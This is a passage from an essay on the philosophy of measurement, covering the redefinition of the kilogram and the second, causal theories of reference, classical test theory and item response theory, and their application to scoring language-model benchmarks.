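The surface of the prototype also collected up to about a microgram of contamination a year from the air, which washing removed. The International Committee for Weights and Measures therefore decided in 1989 that the kilogram was the mass of the prototype immediately after cleaning by a specified method. An operationalist can describe this as one more precaution in the procedure, but the committee added it because dirt had made the cylinder heavier. Under the old wording, taken literally, the cylinder had always been one kilogram, so washing it would have made everything else heavier.

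### From a cylinder to a constant

On 20 May 2019 the kilogram stopped depending on any object. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, a quantity that relates the energy of light to its frequency, at exactly

*h* = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s.

The metre was already defined from the speed of light and the second from an atom of caesium, so only one size of kilogram makes the equation true.

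To find out how heavy something is in these kilograms, a laboratory can use a Kibble balance. It first sends a current *I* through a coil in a magnetic field and adjusts the current until the force on the coil holds up the object, so that *mg* = *BLI*, where *m* is the object's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *B* the strength of the field and *L* the length of the wire. It then moves the coil through the same field at speed *v* and measures the voltage this generates, *U* = *BLv*. The field and the wire are hard to measure accurately, but they drop out when one combines the equations:

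*mgv* = *UI*.

Physicists measure the voltage and current by comparing them with quantum effects whose size depends on *h*. This gives *m* = *hQ*, where *Q* contains only *g*, *v*, some frequencies and known numbers.

Before the kilogram was redefined in May 2019, a laboratory put a mass whose value it knew from the prototype on the balance, and calculated *h* = *m*/*Q*. Now it takes *h* as given and calculates *m* = *hQ*. The apparatus and the readings can be the same in both cases. The redefinition made *h* exact and moved its uncertainty, about one part in a hundred million, to the mass of the prototype, which had been exactly one kilogram. For the prototype, that uncertainty is about 10 micrograms.

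An operationalist can fairly point out that the official value of *h* is still true by decision. Nobody can now measure *h* in these units and find that value wrong, just as nobody could once find that the cylinder was not one kilogram. The digits were chosen so that the new kilogram would match the old one as closely as possible. Different digits would have made the kilogram a different size, which would have inconvenienced many people but would not have made any statement about nature false.

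However, the new definition doesn't mention a procedure. Metrologists distinguish between the definition of a unit and its realisation, which Tal explains as a physical instrument or procedure that approximately satisfies the definition. The Kibble balance is one realisation of the kilogram, and a nearly perfect sphere of silicon is another. The sphere's atoms form a lattice of small cubes with eight atoms in each, so a laboratory can divide the sphere's volume by the volume of one cube and multiply by eight to get the number of atoms, about 2 × 10²⁵ in a kilogram. It then multiplies this number by the mass of one atom, which other experiments relate to *h*, to get the sphere's mass. This is a refined version of the crystal calculation that restored Bridgman's confidence in atomic distances.

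Metrologists treat a difference between the balance and the sphere as a sign that at least one result is wrong. On Bridgman's rule, the two would define separate concepts of mass, and a difference between them would be no cause for concern. Results from different laboratories have proved too scattered for each country to issue kilograms from its own experiment, so metrologists average them and publish an agreed value. The agreed mass of the old prototype was one kilogram minus 2 micrograms from February 2021 and one kilogram minus 7 micrograms from March 2023, each with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

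The laboratories lowered their estimate of the cylinder's mass by 5 micrograms in those two years because they had made new measurements, so the change does not imply that the cylinder itself lost mass. Before 2019 the prototype's mass could not be estimated, because it was one kilogram by definition. The agreed value is partly a convention, since it lets everybody use the same kilogram while the laboratories' results still disagree. But the convention is about which estimate to use, and the laboratories intend to drop it once their results agree to within their uncertainties.

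### Correcting a caesium clock

The second is the clearest example of how people can correct a standard that nothing else outranks. It is defined as the time that a certain kind of radiation from caesium atoms takes to complete 9,192,631,770 cycles. The best caesium clocks, called fountains, toss a cloud of very cold atoms upwards and tune microwaves to them as they rise and fall.

The definition refers to an undisturbed atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory has. At room temperature, for example, heat radiation from the walls of the clock lowers the frequency of the atoms by about 17 parts in 10¹⁵, so an uncorrected clock would lose about half a microsecond a year. Laboratories correct for this, for the magnetic field inside the clock and for collisions between atoms, and attach an uncertainty to each correction.

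An operationalist can again say that the corrections belong to the procedure. But the correction for heat radiation wasn't always part of it. Physicists worked out from theory that heat radiation must affect the clocks, and in the mid-1990s the laboratories agreed to correct for it. The people who maintain international atomic time then found that its rate was off by about two parts in 10¹⁴, and spent the next few years gradually correcting it. The clocks that had been setting the world's time were all at room temperature, so they had agreed with one another even though their second was slightly too long.

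In that case, the best available realisations of the second were all wrong, although every laboratory had followed the accepted procedure correctly. This counted as an error because the definition referred to the caesium atom, and the clocks were only a means of realising it. If the second had been defined as whatever a caesium clock of 1990 showed, the correction would have introduced a new unit.

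Caesium may also soon lose its place in the definition of the second. Clocks that use visible light instead of microwaves differ from one another by less than the uncertainty of the best caesium clocks. In 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which decides on the units, asked for proposals for its 2026 meeting, aiming to adopt a new definition of the second in 2030. If it does, the caesium frequency, now exactly 9,192,631,770 hertz by definition, will become a measured value with an uncertainty, as the prototype's mass did.

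### What the kilogram guaranteed

The programmer's colleagues might cite the kilogram as a precedent. For 130 years, a metal cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, and science did not suffer much. They could argue that a model's coding ability can likewise be defined by its score.

The difference is that the decision gave one cylinder a mass of one kilogram but didn't guarantee the result of weighing anything else. If a grocer's scales showed 1.2 kilograms for a one-kilogram bag of flour, that reading was wrong partly because of how the kilogram was defined. The colleagues' definition would make the result right for every model anyone ever tests, which is like defining mass as whatever the grocer's scales show.

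A closer parallel would be to pick one model, define its coding ability as 100, and express other models' ability as multiples of that. This would be harmless, but it would not settle whether the hidden tests reject working code. It would also have the prototype's weakness. If the company that runs the reference model changed it without telling anyone, every other model's figure might fall that day, and the colleagues would probably suspect the reference model first.

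## Does a measured term refer to something the procedure can miss?

On Kripke's account, "one metre" got its reference when people decided to name the length of a particular bar. Around 1970, Kripke and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that "heat", "gold" and "electricity" work in much the same way, although nobody made such a decision about them. People attach a word to some samples or effects, and from then on it refers to whatever underlies them, even if nobody yet knows what that is. If "temperature" works like this, any test for temperature can turn out to be wrong.

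### Words for things nobody understands yet

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke says that people picked out heat as whatever causes a certain sensation in them, and that physicists later found this to be the motion of molecules. The sensation only fixed what the word "heat" refers to, so if human nerves had worked differently and fires had felt cold, fires would still have been hot. Kripke thought people could even be wrong about every sign they go by. In a passage that deRosset (2011) quotes in a course handout, he imagines a surprising discovery about tigers, that optical illusions or other errors had misled everyone and tigers have none of the properties by which people first identified them.

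Philosophers call this a causal theory of reference, because a chain of causes connects the speaker with the thing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chain starts when some people name a sample, and they then pass the word to others, who pass it on. People who learn the word this way may know little about the thing. Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the difference.

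Putnam's best-known example is a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 no test on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that "water" on Earth referred to H₂O even then, so a traveller from Earth who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though nobody could have shown it for another fifty years. He describes an operational definition of water as "simply a way of pointing out a standard". On his view, water is whatever is the same liquid as most of the local stuff that passes the test, so a sample can pass the test without being water.

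Putnam applied the idea to physical quantities in "Explanation and Reference" (1973). He imagines standing next to Benjamin Franklin during the kite experiment. Franklin tells him that electricity behaves in some ways like a liquid, collects in clouds and comes down as lightning. Even if this description is only roughly right, Putnam can now use "electricity" to refer to the quantity responsible for these effects, and so can anyone who learns the word from him.

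### Archimedes' gold

On the rival view, "gold" means whatever passes the tests in use at the time, so the Greek word for gold meant whatever passed the Greek tests. Putnam asks us to suppose that some piece of metal would have passed every test Archimedes had, although we can now show that it isn't gold. A gold-coated bar of tungsten, which chemists first isolated in 1783, would probably have passed. Archimedes is supposed to have tested a crown by the water it displaced, and tungsten's density is within half a percent of gold's.

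Suppose a bar passed the Greek test for gold but fails a modern chemical test. A strict operationalist has to say that it was gold in the Greek sense. Putnam says that Archimedes would have called it gold and been wrong. If Putnam is right, the argument that a defining procedure can't err starts from a false premise, because whether something is gold depends on what the metal is rather than on the procedure. The Greek and modern tests are then two ways of identifying the same metal, and replacing one with the other can be a correction.

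Putnam thinks that having the best theory available today entitles us to say that Archimedes would have been wrong to call the bar gold. He admits that this satisfies only people who are already inclined to realism. To an anti-realist, our theory is just ours, and judging Archimedes by it is as arbitrary as judging him by a Neanderthal's. Putnam advises her to stop asking what the Greek word was true of and to say instead that the evidence justified calling the bar gold then and doesn't now.

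But Archimedes could have been persuaded without learning any modern theory, if someone had put the bar in a furnace next to his other gold. Gold melts at 1,064°C and tungsten at about 3,400°C, so the gold skin would have melted and exposed a solid grey bar. By his own standards, he would presumably have taken back what he said. Putnam makes a similar point about experiments that Archimedes might have watched. An anti-realist can accept this point too, since it requires only that Archimedes cared about more than the water test. A strict operationalist can't, because on her view he would have had no reason to take anything back.

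### Boyd on instruments

The philosopher Richard Boyd gave measurement a larger part in the theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* (2002), he takes "electron density" as his example. An operationalist would define it with a sentence of this form:

the electron density of a region is *x* if and only if instrument *E*, applied to that region, gives the value *x*.

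For an operationalist, this is true purely by a decision about words, so, as with Green's watches, no other instrument could measure the same thing better. Yet physicists routinely replace instruments with more accurate ones, often after a new theory has helped them understand what was disturbing the old one. Boyd says that most logical empiricists, though suspicious of unobservable things, felt compelled to reject operationalism because of cases like this. He also warns against a similar-sounding definition, "whatever magnitude instruments like *E* reliably measure", which is realist because a particular instrument can fail to measure the magnitude.

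For Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, a word refers to a thing if, generally and over time, the thing's real properties reliably regulate what people say with the word. "Temperature" refers to temperature because when a bath gets hotter, the mercury rises and people say the bath is hotter. When the glass distorts the readings, thermometers disagree, as Regnault's did, and people build better ones. Measuring therefore helps connect the word to the quantity, and Boyd thinks this accounts for the grain of truth in operationalism. *Boyd's pragmatist theory of reference, maybe* (2018) contrasts this view with theories that base reference on how a term was first used. For Boyd, reference depends on whether the community is on course to make its talk fit the world.

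Boyd's main argument for realism is that nothing else explains why scientific methods work. Scientists rely on their theories when they design instruments and decide which results to trust. If the theories were badly wrong, the methods should fail, but people have used them to build aeroplanes that seldom crash. Putnam (1975) puts the typical realist's charge more strongly, saying that positivist or operationalist views make the success of science a miracle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered in 1980 that the surviving theories predict well because scientists drop the ones that predict badly. Realists reply that this explains why we have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds.

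Strict operationalists can't use van Fraassen's answer to defend their definitions, though. As Boyd points out, van Fraassen accepts that words like "electron" are meant to refer to something beyond the instruments. He only denies that science could give us knowledge of it.

### Which of the causes?

Oceanographers used to lower two mercury thermometers into the sea together, one sealed in a strong glass case and the other exposed. Pressure squeezed the exposed bulb and pushed its mercury up by about a degree for every hundred metres of depth, so oceanographers could work out the depth from the difference between the readings. Both temperature and pressure therefore affected the height of the exposed column. If "temperature" refers to whatever makes mercury rise, why doesn't it refer to some combination of temperature and pressure?

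Pointing at a sample and naming it doesn't settle which kind of thing the name refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as". Someone who points at a nugget of gold and names the stuff is also pointing at a metal, a chemical element and something yellow. Putnam partly dealt with this by letting the speaker add a general word, as in "this liquid is water". But that word describes the sample, and the description can be false. For centuries many people took whales to be fish. If being a fish had been part of what fixed the reference of "whale", the word would have referred to nothing.

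Boyd's version handles the thermometer case better. The exposed thermometer would show about 22°C at a depth of two thousand metres, where the water is at 2°C. But people already expected warm things to warm cold things, and a sample from that depth, kept in an insulated bottle, would cool any room-temperature object put into it. So they treated pressure as a disturbance and shielded the bulb. Temperature then regulated what they said about temperature. These investigators were acting on expectations about hot and cold that earlier ones shared, which is a reply to the objection that the meaning of an eighteenth-century word shouldn't depend on what people did a hundred years later.

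In other cases, earlier expectations don't settle what a term refers to. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh about twice as much as usual, freezes at nearly 4°C. Nothing anyone thought or did in 1750 seems to decide whether it is the same liquid as the one people named water. Putnam held that which similarities matter depends partly on our interests. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this commits him to several notions of being the same substance, each belonging to some theory, and that his account therefore doesn't guarantee that a word keeps its reference when beliefs change. If so, some changes of procedure are partly corrections and partly choices about what to measure.

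### When nothing is there

Lavoisier and many other chemists of his time thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. In the 1780s he and Laplace measured how much heat a body gave off by weighing the water from the ice it melted. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the cannon, which is hard to explain if the metal holds a fixed stock of fluid. Caloric does not exist, but the melted ice did measure something, which physicists now describe as energy passing from the body to the ice.

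If a word refers to whatever causes certain effects, "caloric" referred to that energy all along rather than to nothing, and Lavoisier was merely wrong about some of its properties. By the same reasoning, "phlogiston", the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, would refer to whatever is responsible for burning, and oxygen is a good candidate. But Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with the phlogiston removed, so if phlogiston is oxygen, he was describing oxygen as air with the oxygen removed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested in 1978 that we should consider each of Priestley's uses of the term separately. On this view, Priestley referred to oxygen when he described the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he relied on the theory of phlogiston to pick something out.

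A causal theory of reference without descriptions makes it too easy for a term to refer. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg proposed in 1982 that physicists who wrote about the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, had been referring to the electromagnetic field. Larry Laudan objected that if terms from such mistaken theories refer, the fact that a term refers does little to explain why its theory succeeded. This would also be an odd reply to the operationalist, because a term that can't fail to refer has much the same problem as a procedure that can't give a wrong result.

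So the reference has to depend on some description, and the question is how much. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) goes to the other extreme and uses the whole theory in which the new word occurs. We replace the word with a blank, and the word names whatever fills the blank. "Electron" would then mean the thing that plays the role described in the theory of electrons, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains. If we applied this strictly, one false sentence about electrons would leave the word without a reference, so Lewis let a word name something that nearly fits the theory.

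Papineau (1996) thinks that nothing decides exactly which assumptions belong to a term's definition, and that this usually does no harm. For example, people believed that temperature is higher in things that feel hotter, that it becomes equal in things left in contact, and that ice always melts at the same temperature. If we leave any of these out of the definition, the rest probably still pick out the same quantity. But with "caloric", the choice matters: if the definition includes being a fluid that nobody can create, the word refers to nothing, and if it doesn't, the word may refer to energy. Papineau says scientists have to refine the definition in such cases, though with caloric they gave up the word.

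### Newton's mass

Thomas Kuhn argued that Newton and Einstein did not mean the same thing by "mass", because Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. In his view, Einstein's theory was therefore not a more accurate account of the quantity Newton had studied. As Boyd explains in his encyclopedia entry, this argument assumes that a scientific word refers to whatever fits the basic laws in which it occurs, so changing the laws changes what the word refers to. Causal theories of reference became popular among realists largely as a way to avoid this conclusion.

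Hartry Field showed in 1973 that the way out isn't straightforward. Relativity contains two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. One is the rest mass, *m*₀, which is the same for every observer. The other is the relativistic mass, which is the total energy divided by *c*², and which grows with speed:

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Newton believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true of rest mass, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Both quantities caused his measurements, so looking at the causes doesn't help us decide which one his word "mass" referred to. The two differ by only 5 parts in a billion even at the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second.

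Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each of two quantities, relativistic mass and rest mass. He proposed that a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true. Newton's beliefs that mass is the same for all observers and that momentum is mass times velocity are each neither true nor false, but the claim that both hold is false, because neither quantity satisfies both.

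What a term refers to affects what counts as a correction. Between 1901 and 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann deflected fast electrons from radium in electric and magnetic fields and concluded that their mass increased with speed. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is about 2.3 times the rest mass. The increase he found was real if "mass" meant relativistic mass, but if it meant rest mass, the increase was an effect of speed that he should have corrected for. Until physicists separated the two, there was no fact about which one "mass" meant. Boyd holds that such a separation continues the old reference in a more precise form. Kuhn's defenders can fairly reply that the old word did not refer to a single quantity, so there was no single reference to continue.

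### Putnam's later doubts

Putnam himself came to think that the causal theory could not fix reference in the way realists wanted. For any set of sentences, one can match words with things in strange ways that keep all the true sentences true, even though "cat" refers to something other than cats. Realists reply that causal connections determine the right match, but the word "causes" can be reinterpreted too. Putnam said that no "metaphysical glue" attaches it to one relation, and he dismissed the causal answer as just more theory.

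Devitt (2022) replies that Putnam's argument begs the question. Someone can also ask how "causes" refers, but that question has the same kind of answer and doesn't undermine a causal explanation of how "cat" refers. Putnam can respond that he was asking how any such explanation connects to the world at all. But if his argument works, it applies equally to the words in a written procedure, such as "rod", "acid" and "hidden test", so operationalists are no better off.

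Other philosophers think that both sides expect too much of reference. *External Reference and Residual Magic* argues that Putnam's causal account still assumed a literal, substantive relation between words and the world, and that he should have given up this assumption. On such a view, there may be little more to say than that "temperature" refers to temperature. Someone who holds it can still say that a thermometer in a bath reads two degrees too high, because that claim is about the thermometer and the bath and requires no theory of reference.

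### What "intelligence" would have to be

Putnam's *Is Semantics Possible* (1970) describes natural kinds as classes of things whose usual characteristics are "held together" or explained by deep-lying mechanisms. Gold's colour, softness and weight all come from the structure of its atoms. For "intelligence" to refer the way "gold" does, the things that first led people to talk about it, such as quick learning, good school marks and skill at puzzles, would have to come mostly from one underlying attribute, and psychologists' revisions to their tests would have to track that attribute. A test could then miss the attribute, as Archimedes' test would have missed the tungsten.

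Researchers might find two attributes instead of one. Putnam's example is jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel much the same but have quite different chemistry. If "intelligence" is like "jade", a test can mismeasure either attribute, but there is no single quantity that its total score could get wrong.

Abilities might instead support one another without a common cause, as in the network models. Boyd allows for natural kinds of roughly this sort, which he describes as families of properties that cluster imperfectly and have no exact boundaries. On that account, a test that ranked a very able child below a severely impaired one would be plainly wrong, but there might be no fact about which of two children with different strengths is more intelligent.

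The anti-realist has a better case with psychological terms than with gold. Two psychologists could know everything about how a child thinks and still disagree about whether her gift for music is part of her intelligence, whereas two metallurgists who knew everything about a bar would agree on whether it was gold. Maul, Irribarra and Wilson (2016), in *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement*, observe that psychologists agree much less about the meaning of their concepts than physicists do. They add that the abilities schools try to teach depend to an important extent on social and historical concerns, and ask how something people have constructed could be a quantity, or a real property at all.

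People group cyanide, snake venom and carbon monoxide together as poisons because they care about staying alive, not because of any shared chemistry. Yet a procedure for detecting poison can still miss one. Suppose a king's taster eats some of every dish and the king waits an hour before eating. Death cap mushrooms would pass, because they usually take more than six hours to make anyone ill. The king would be wrong to call the dish safe, even if poisons share no hidden essence, because by "poison" he means something that harms people who swallow it, not just something that makes his taster ill within the hour.

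Mathematical ability may be like this. Suppose an examining board counts algebra and geometry equally. A pupil who scores 80 in algebra and 50 in geometry gets 65. If the board decides that algebra matters more and gives it 70% of the weight, she gets 71. Neither total corrects the other, because the board has changed what it wants to know. But suppose the board wanted to find out who could cope with an electrician's apprenticeship, and then learned that apprentices spend their days on ratios and circuit diagrams, which the exam left out. The exam would then have failed to measure what the board had already set out to measure.

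The programmer and her colleagues could disagree in either way. If she wants readable code to count towards coding ability and they don't, they have to decide what they are interested in, and an experiment can't settle that. But they all wanted to know whether the model can write programs that work, and they counted ten working programs as failures.

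## Is the true score of test theory a truth the test can miss?

Psychologists have a term, "true score", for what the programmer seems to need, a right score that the actual score can miss. In classical test theory, each score is the sum of a true score and an error. The idea goes back to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the average verdict of competent critics on an essay as the true verdict and their departures from it as errors, as astronomers did with their observations. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its standard form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). According to *Perspectives on Psychometrics Interviews with 20 Past Psychometric Society Presidents*, eight of the 20 named the book the most significant work in the history of their field.

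### An average over impossible repetitions

Let *X* be the score someone gets on one sitting of a test. Lord and Novick imagine the same person taking the same test over and over, and they define the true score *T* as the average of *X* over those repetitions. The error is whatever is left, *E* = *X* − *T*, so

*X* = *T* + *E*.

Because a person's true score *T* is defined as the average of their observed scores *X*, their errors *E* = *X* − *T* must average to zero, and nobody has to check that they do.

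Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contrasts this with the astronomy that Edgeworth borrowed from. An astronomer also averages many measurements of a planet's position, but her assumption that the errors cancel out may be wrong. If her telescope's mount is tilted, her readings will cluster around the wrong point. In Lord and Novick's theory, the point they cluster around is the true score by definition. Borsboom opens his chapter with Philip Levy's 1969 remark, "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory".

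Nobody can carry out the repetitions, because people remember their answers and get tired. Lord and Novick rely on a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which someone asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, many times. Mr Brown's true score is the proportion of favourable answers. Borsboom adds that the experiment would also need a time machine, because the true score belongs to one moment and Mr Brown may think differently next week.

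The thought experiment is close to routine with a language model. Researchers can run the same version repeatedly, starting a new session each time so that the model has no memory of earlier runs. By running the benchmark enough times, they can get as close to the model's true score as they like.

This also means the programmer's colleagues don't have to say that a model with different scores on five runs has five coding abilities. If coding ability is *T*, the model has one coding ability, and the score on any single run can differ from it. Maul and colleagues ask of an attribute defined by a procedure, "what is there to be in error about?" A classical test theorist can answer that the error is about *T*.

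### Where a constant bias goes

Suppose we want to measure a value *V*, and the test always adds the same bias *b* and a random amount *e* that averages zero. The observed score is then *X* = *V* + *b* + *e*. The true score is the average of *X*, which is *V* + *b*, so it includes the bias, and only *e* counts as error.

Take the earlier test with 100 questions and five wrong entries in its key, on which the model's expected score was 90.3. That expected score is *T*. If the answers are independent, a question that the model scores on with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, which comes to

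95 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 4.56.

The standard deviation of one run is the square root of this variance, about 2.1 points. The standard error of the mean is about 0.2 after 100 runs and about 0.02 after 10,000. As the number of runs grows, the mean approaches 90.3, not 95, the expected score with the repaired key. After 100 runs, 95 is more than twenty standard errors from the mean, so a researcher who looked only at the runs would be practically certain that the model's score on the test was not 95.

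New questions would not help either. Suppose a different person wrote 100 new questions for each run and got five entries wrong at random. The mistakes would fall on different questions each time, but this model would lose a point for nearly every one, so the average would still be 90.3.

### Reliability

Psychologists usually report the precision of a test as its reliability, which describes a group of people and not one person. Since *E* averages zero for everyone, whatever their true score, *T* and *E* are uncorrelated in the group, and the variance of the scores is the sum of two parts:

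Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*).

Reliability is Var(*T*) / Var(*X*), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Nobody observes *T*, but reliability can be calculated from two sets of scores. If everyone takes the test twice with independent errors, the scores *T* + *E*₁ and *T* + *E*₂ have only *T* in common, so their covariance is Var(*T*) and their correlation is the reliability. Because people remember the first sitting, psychologists usually correlate two similar tests, or two halves of one test, which gives only an estimate or a lower limit.

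Now give the test with the five wrong keys to a large group of models. Suppose their probability of getting a good question right averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that each model gives the wrongly keyed answer 1% of the time. The variance of the true scores is then 95² × 0.10² = 90.25, and the average error variance is about 14.3, so the reliability is

90.25 / (90.25 + 14.3) = 0.863.

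With the repaired key, the reliability would be 100 / 115 = 0.870. Nobody could tell from either figure whether the key was right. Averaging 100 runs for each model would raise the reliability to 0.998 with all five mistakes still in the key.

A wrong key can even raise reliability. If half the models shared the key-writer's misconceptions and always gave the five wrong answers in the key, while the other half never did, those five items would separate the two halves in the same way on every run, and the reliability would be 0.871.

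Reliability also depends on which models take the test. If the models were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the same test with the same key would have a reliability of only 0.19.

### Borsboom's objection

Borsboom argues that the true score, despite its name, is an operationalist notion. Many psychologists think of it as the real value of the attribute, an idea Lord and Novick called "Platonic". Borsboom considers this a mistake and quotes a textbook that calls the true score "the construct we are attempting to measure".

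His clearest example is a test for Alzheimer's disease. When he wrote, doctors could be certain of the diagnosis only after an autopsy. In the example, having the disease is coded as 1 and not having it as 0, and the test detects 80% of cases, missing the rest through random equipment failures. A patient with the disease has the value 1, but her true score is 0.8, the average of her results over many repetitions. If the test correctly clears 70% of healthy people, a healthy man has the value 0 and a true score of 0.3. Whenever a yes-or-no test makes random mistakes, the true score differs from the actual value. Lord and Novick acknowledged that "in general the two concepts and definitions" do not agree.

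Borsboom also points out that every test, however silly, has a true score. He invents one that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, sets them a sum, asks whether they are over six feet tall, and multiplies the total by the number of letters in their name. This test would probably be very reliable, because people's heights and names don't change between repetitions.

Each true score belongs to one test, and this is the objection that connects *T* most closely with Bridgman. If *T* is the average score on one intelligence test, another intelligence test has another *T*. The theory allows two tests to be "parallel", meaning that everyone has the same true score and the same error variance on both. But such tests are very hard to find, and Borsboom argues that even if two tests were parallel, their averages would only happen to be equal. He concludes that anyone who identifies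 intelligence with a true score has to be an operationalist about intelligence, and he doubts that many psychologists would accept this.

He also complains that it isn't clear what should vary between the repetitions. Suppose a model scores three points lower with one particular wording of the instructions. The three-point loss is part of *T* if every run uses that wording, but part of the error if each run picks a wording at random. Letting only irrelevant things vary requires first deciding what is relevant to the ability, and the theory was supposed to help with that. Researchers can rerun a model, so its true score is less fanciful than Mr Brown's, but they still have to decide what should vary between runs.

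### What a defender can say

The simplest reply is that Lord and Novick never offered *T* as the attribute being measured. They separated how a score varies from whether the test measures what it should, and judged the latter, validity, by how *T* relates to something outside the test. Maul and colleagues quote their view that "nowhere is there any necessary implication that traits exist", only that people behave as if they had them. On this reading, the true score is the score without the luck. It is useful to know because the programmer would have wasted her time reading 70 programs if the model's low score had been a fluke.

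I think this reply is correct, but it does not answer her complaint. Each key has its own *T*, so 95 does not correct 90.3, just as under the strict definition. As *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics* points out, a realist can also write *X* = *T* + *E* and let *T* stand for the actual value of the attribute. But then the errors may not average zero, and she has to find out whether they do.

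Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) offer a more ambitious defence in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, although Borsboom has also criticised true scores. They argue that psychologists should go on counting right answers because, under many models with a latent variable, people with a higher total tend to have more of the attribute. The total therefore ranks people sensibly even if it doesn't define anything.

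But this justifies the total by a latent variable, not by *T*. It also requires that people with more of the attribute are more likely to score on each question, and a wrong answer key can reverse this. A response to their article, *practical implications of sum scores being psychometrics greatest accomplishment*, adds that it is hard to show that a total represents a single attribute using only the few assumptions of classical test theory. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) answers that different methods of building a test often give similar results anyway. This suggests that the choice of method often matters little, but methods that give similar results can share a mistake.

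### One ability behind many questions

Latent variable models start with the attribute and treat the answers as its effects. In item response theory, a common family of such models, each person has an ability θ, and each question has its own curve giving the probability of a right answer at each level of θ. For multiple-choice questions, one widely used curve is

*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)]).

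Here *c* is the chance of guessing right, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. *P* is close to *c* for someone with very little ability and close to 1 for someone with a great deal of it.

If a person has θ = 1 and the questions have *a* = 1 and four options, so that *c* = 0.25, the formula gives her a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.881 = 0.91 of correctly answering an easy question with *b* = −1, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.269 = 0.45 for a hard one with *b* = 2. Her true score is therefore 91 on a test of 100 such easy questions and 45 on a test of 100 such hard ones. Classical test theory treats these only as two true scores, while the formula explains the difference as the effect of one ability on questions of different difficulty.

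θ gives the programmer what was needed, a quantity that does not depend on the answer key and that the old key could therefore get wrong. When someone repairs the key to the 100-question test, the model's true score goes from 90.3 to 95, but its θ stays the same. A tester who has worked out θ from the good questions may also notice that a badly keyed question doesn't behave like the others. The assumption that one ability lies behind all the answers could itself be false. If it is true, then among people with the same θ, success on one question should not predict success on another, and testers can check whether this is roughly so.

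The model's formula contains only the difference θ − *b*, so adding the same amount to everyone's ability and to every question's difficulty changes nothing observable. If, for instance, a clumsy answer format made every question harder by the same amount, nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the questions were harder or the people less able.

The formula doesn't specify what θ is, either. If a coding test uses only one programming language, θ may just be familiarity with that language, even if the curves fit well. Borsboom holds that the model makes sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the test, but a good fit doesn't prove that it does. Abilities that help each other grow, as in the mutualism model, would also produce correlated answers. *Statistics is not measurement* also objects that psychometricians design their instruments to yield data with convenient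 statistical properties. If testers drop the questions that don't fit the model, we should expect the rest to fit.

### Capabilities behind 4,395 language models

Kearns (2025) applied latent variables to AI benchmarks in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns objects that researchers report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. If several benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should agree with one another, and should agree more with one another than with scores on, say, history benchmarks. Psychologists call the first condition convergent validity and the second discriminant validity.

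Kearns examined the accuracy of 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The tasks include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them around. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables that would account for such correlations. In an ordinary version, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor on the same leaderboard and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thought it mostly reflected model size, since larger language models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each score, the average correlation fell from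 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. It lets a model's size influence its capabilities, and it replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve adapted from the formula above. The dominant factor split into three factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple listing and parsing, the second on tasks that seem to require a feel for meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third on tasks where the model must track several steps.

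Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But in the thesis's version with the S-shaped curve and without size, the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the general factor, and adding size made little difference. Size still accounted for between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors.

The measures of fit are also mixed. Among the versions with the curve, adding size improved two criteria that penalise complexity and worsened the other four measures that Kearns reports.

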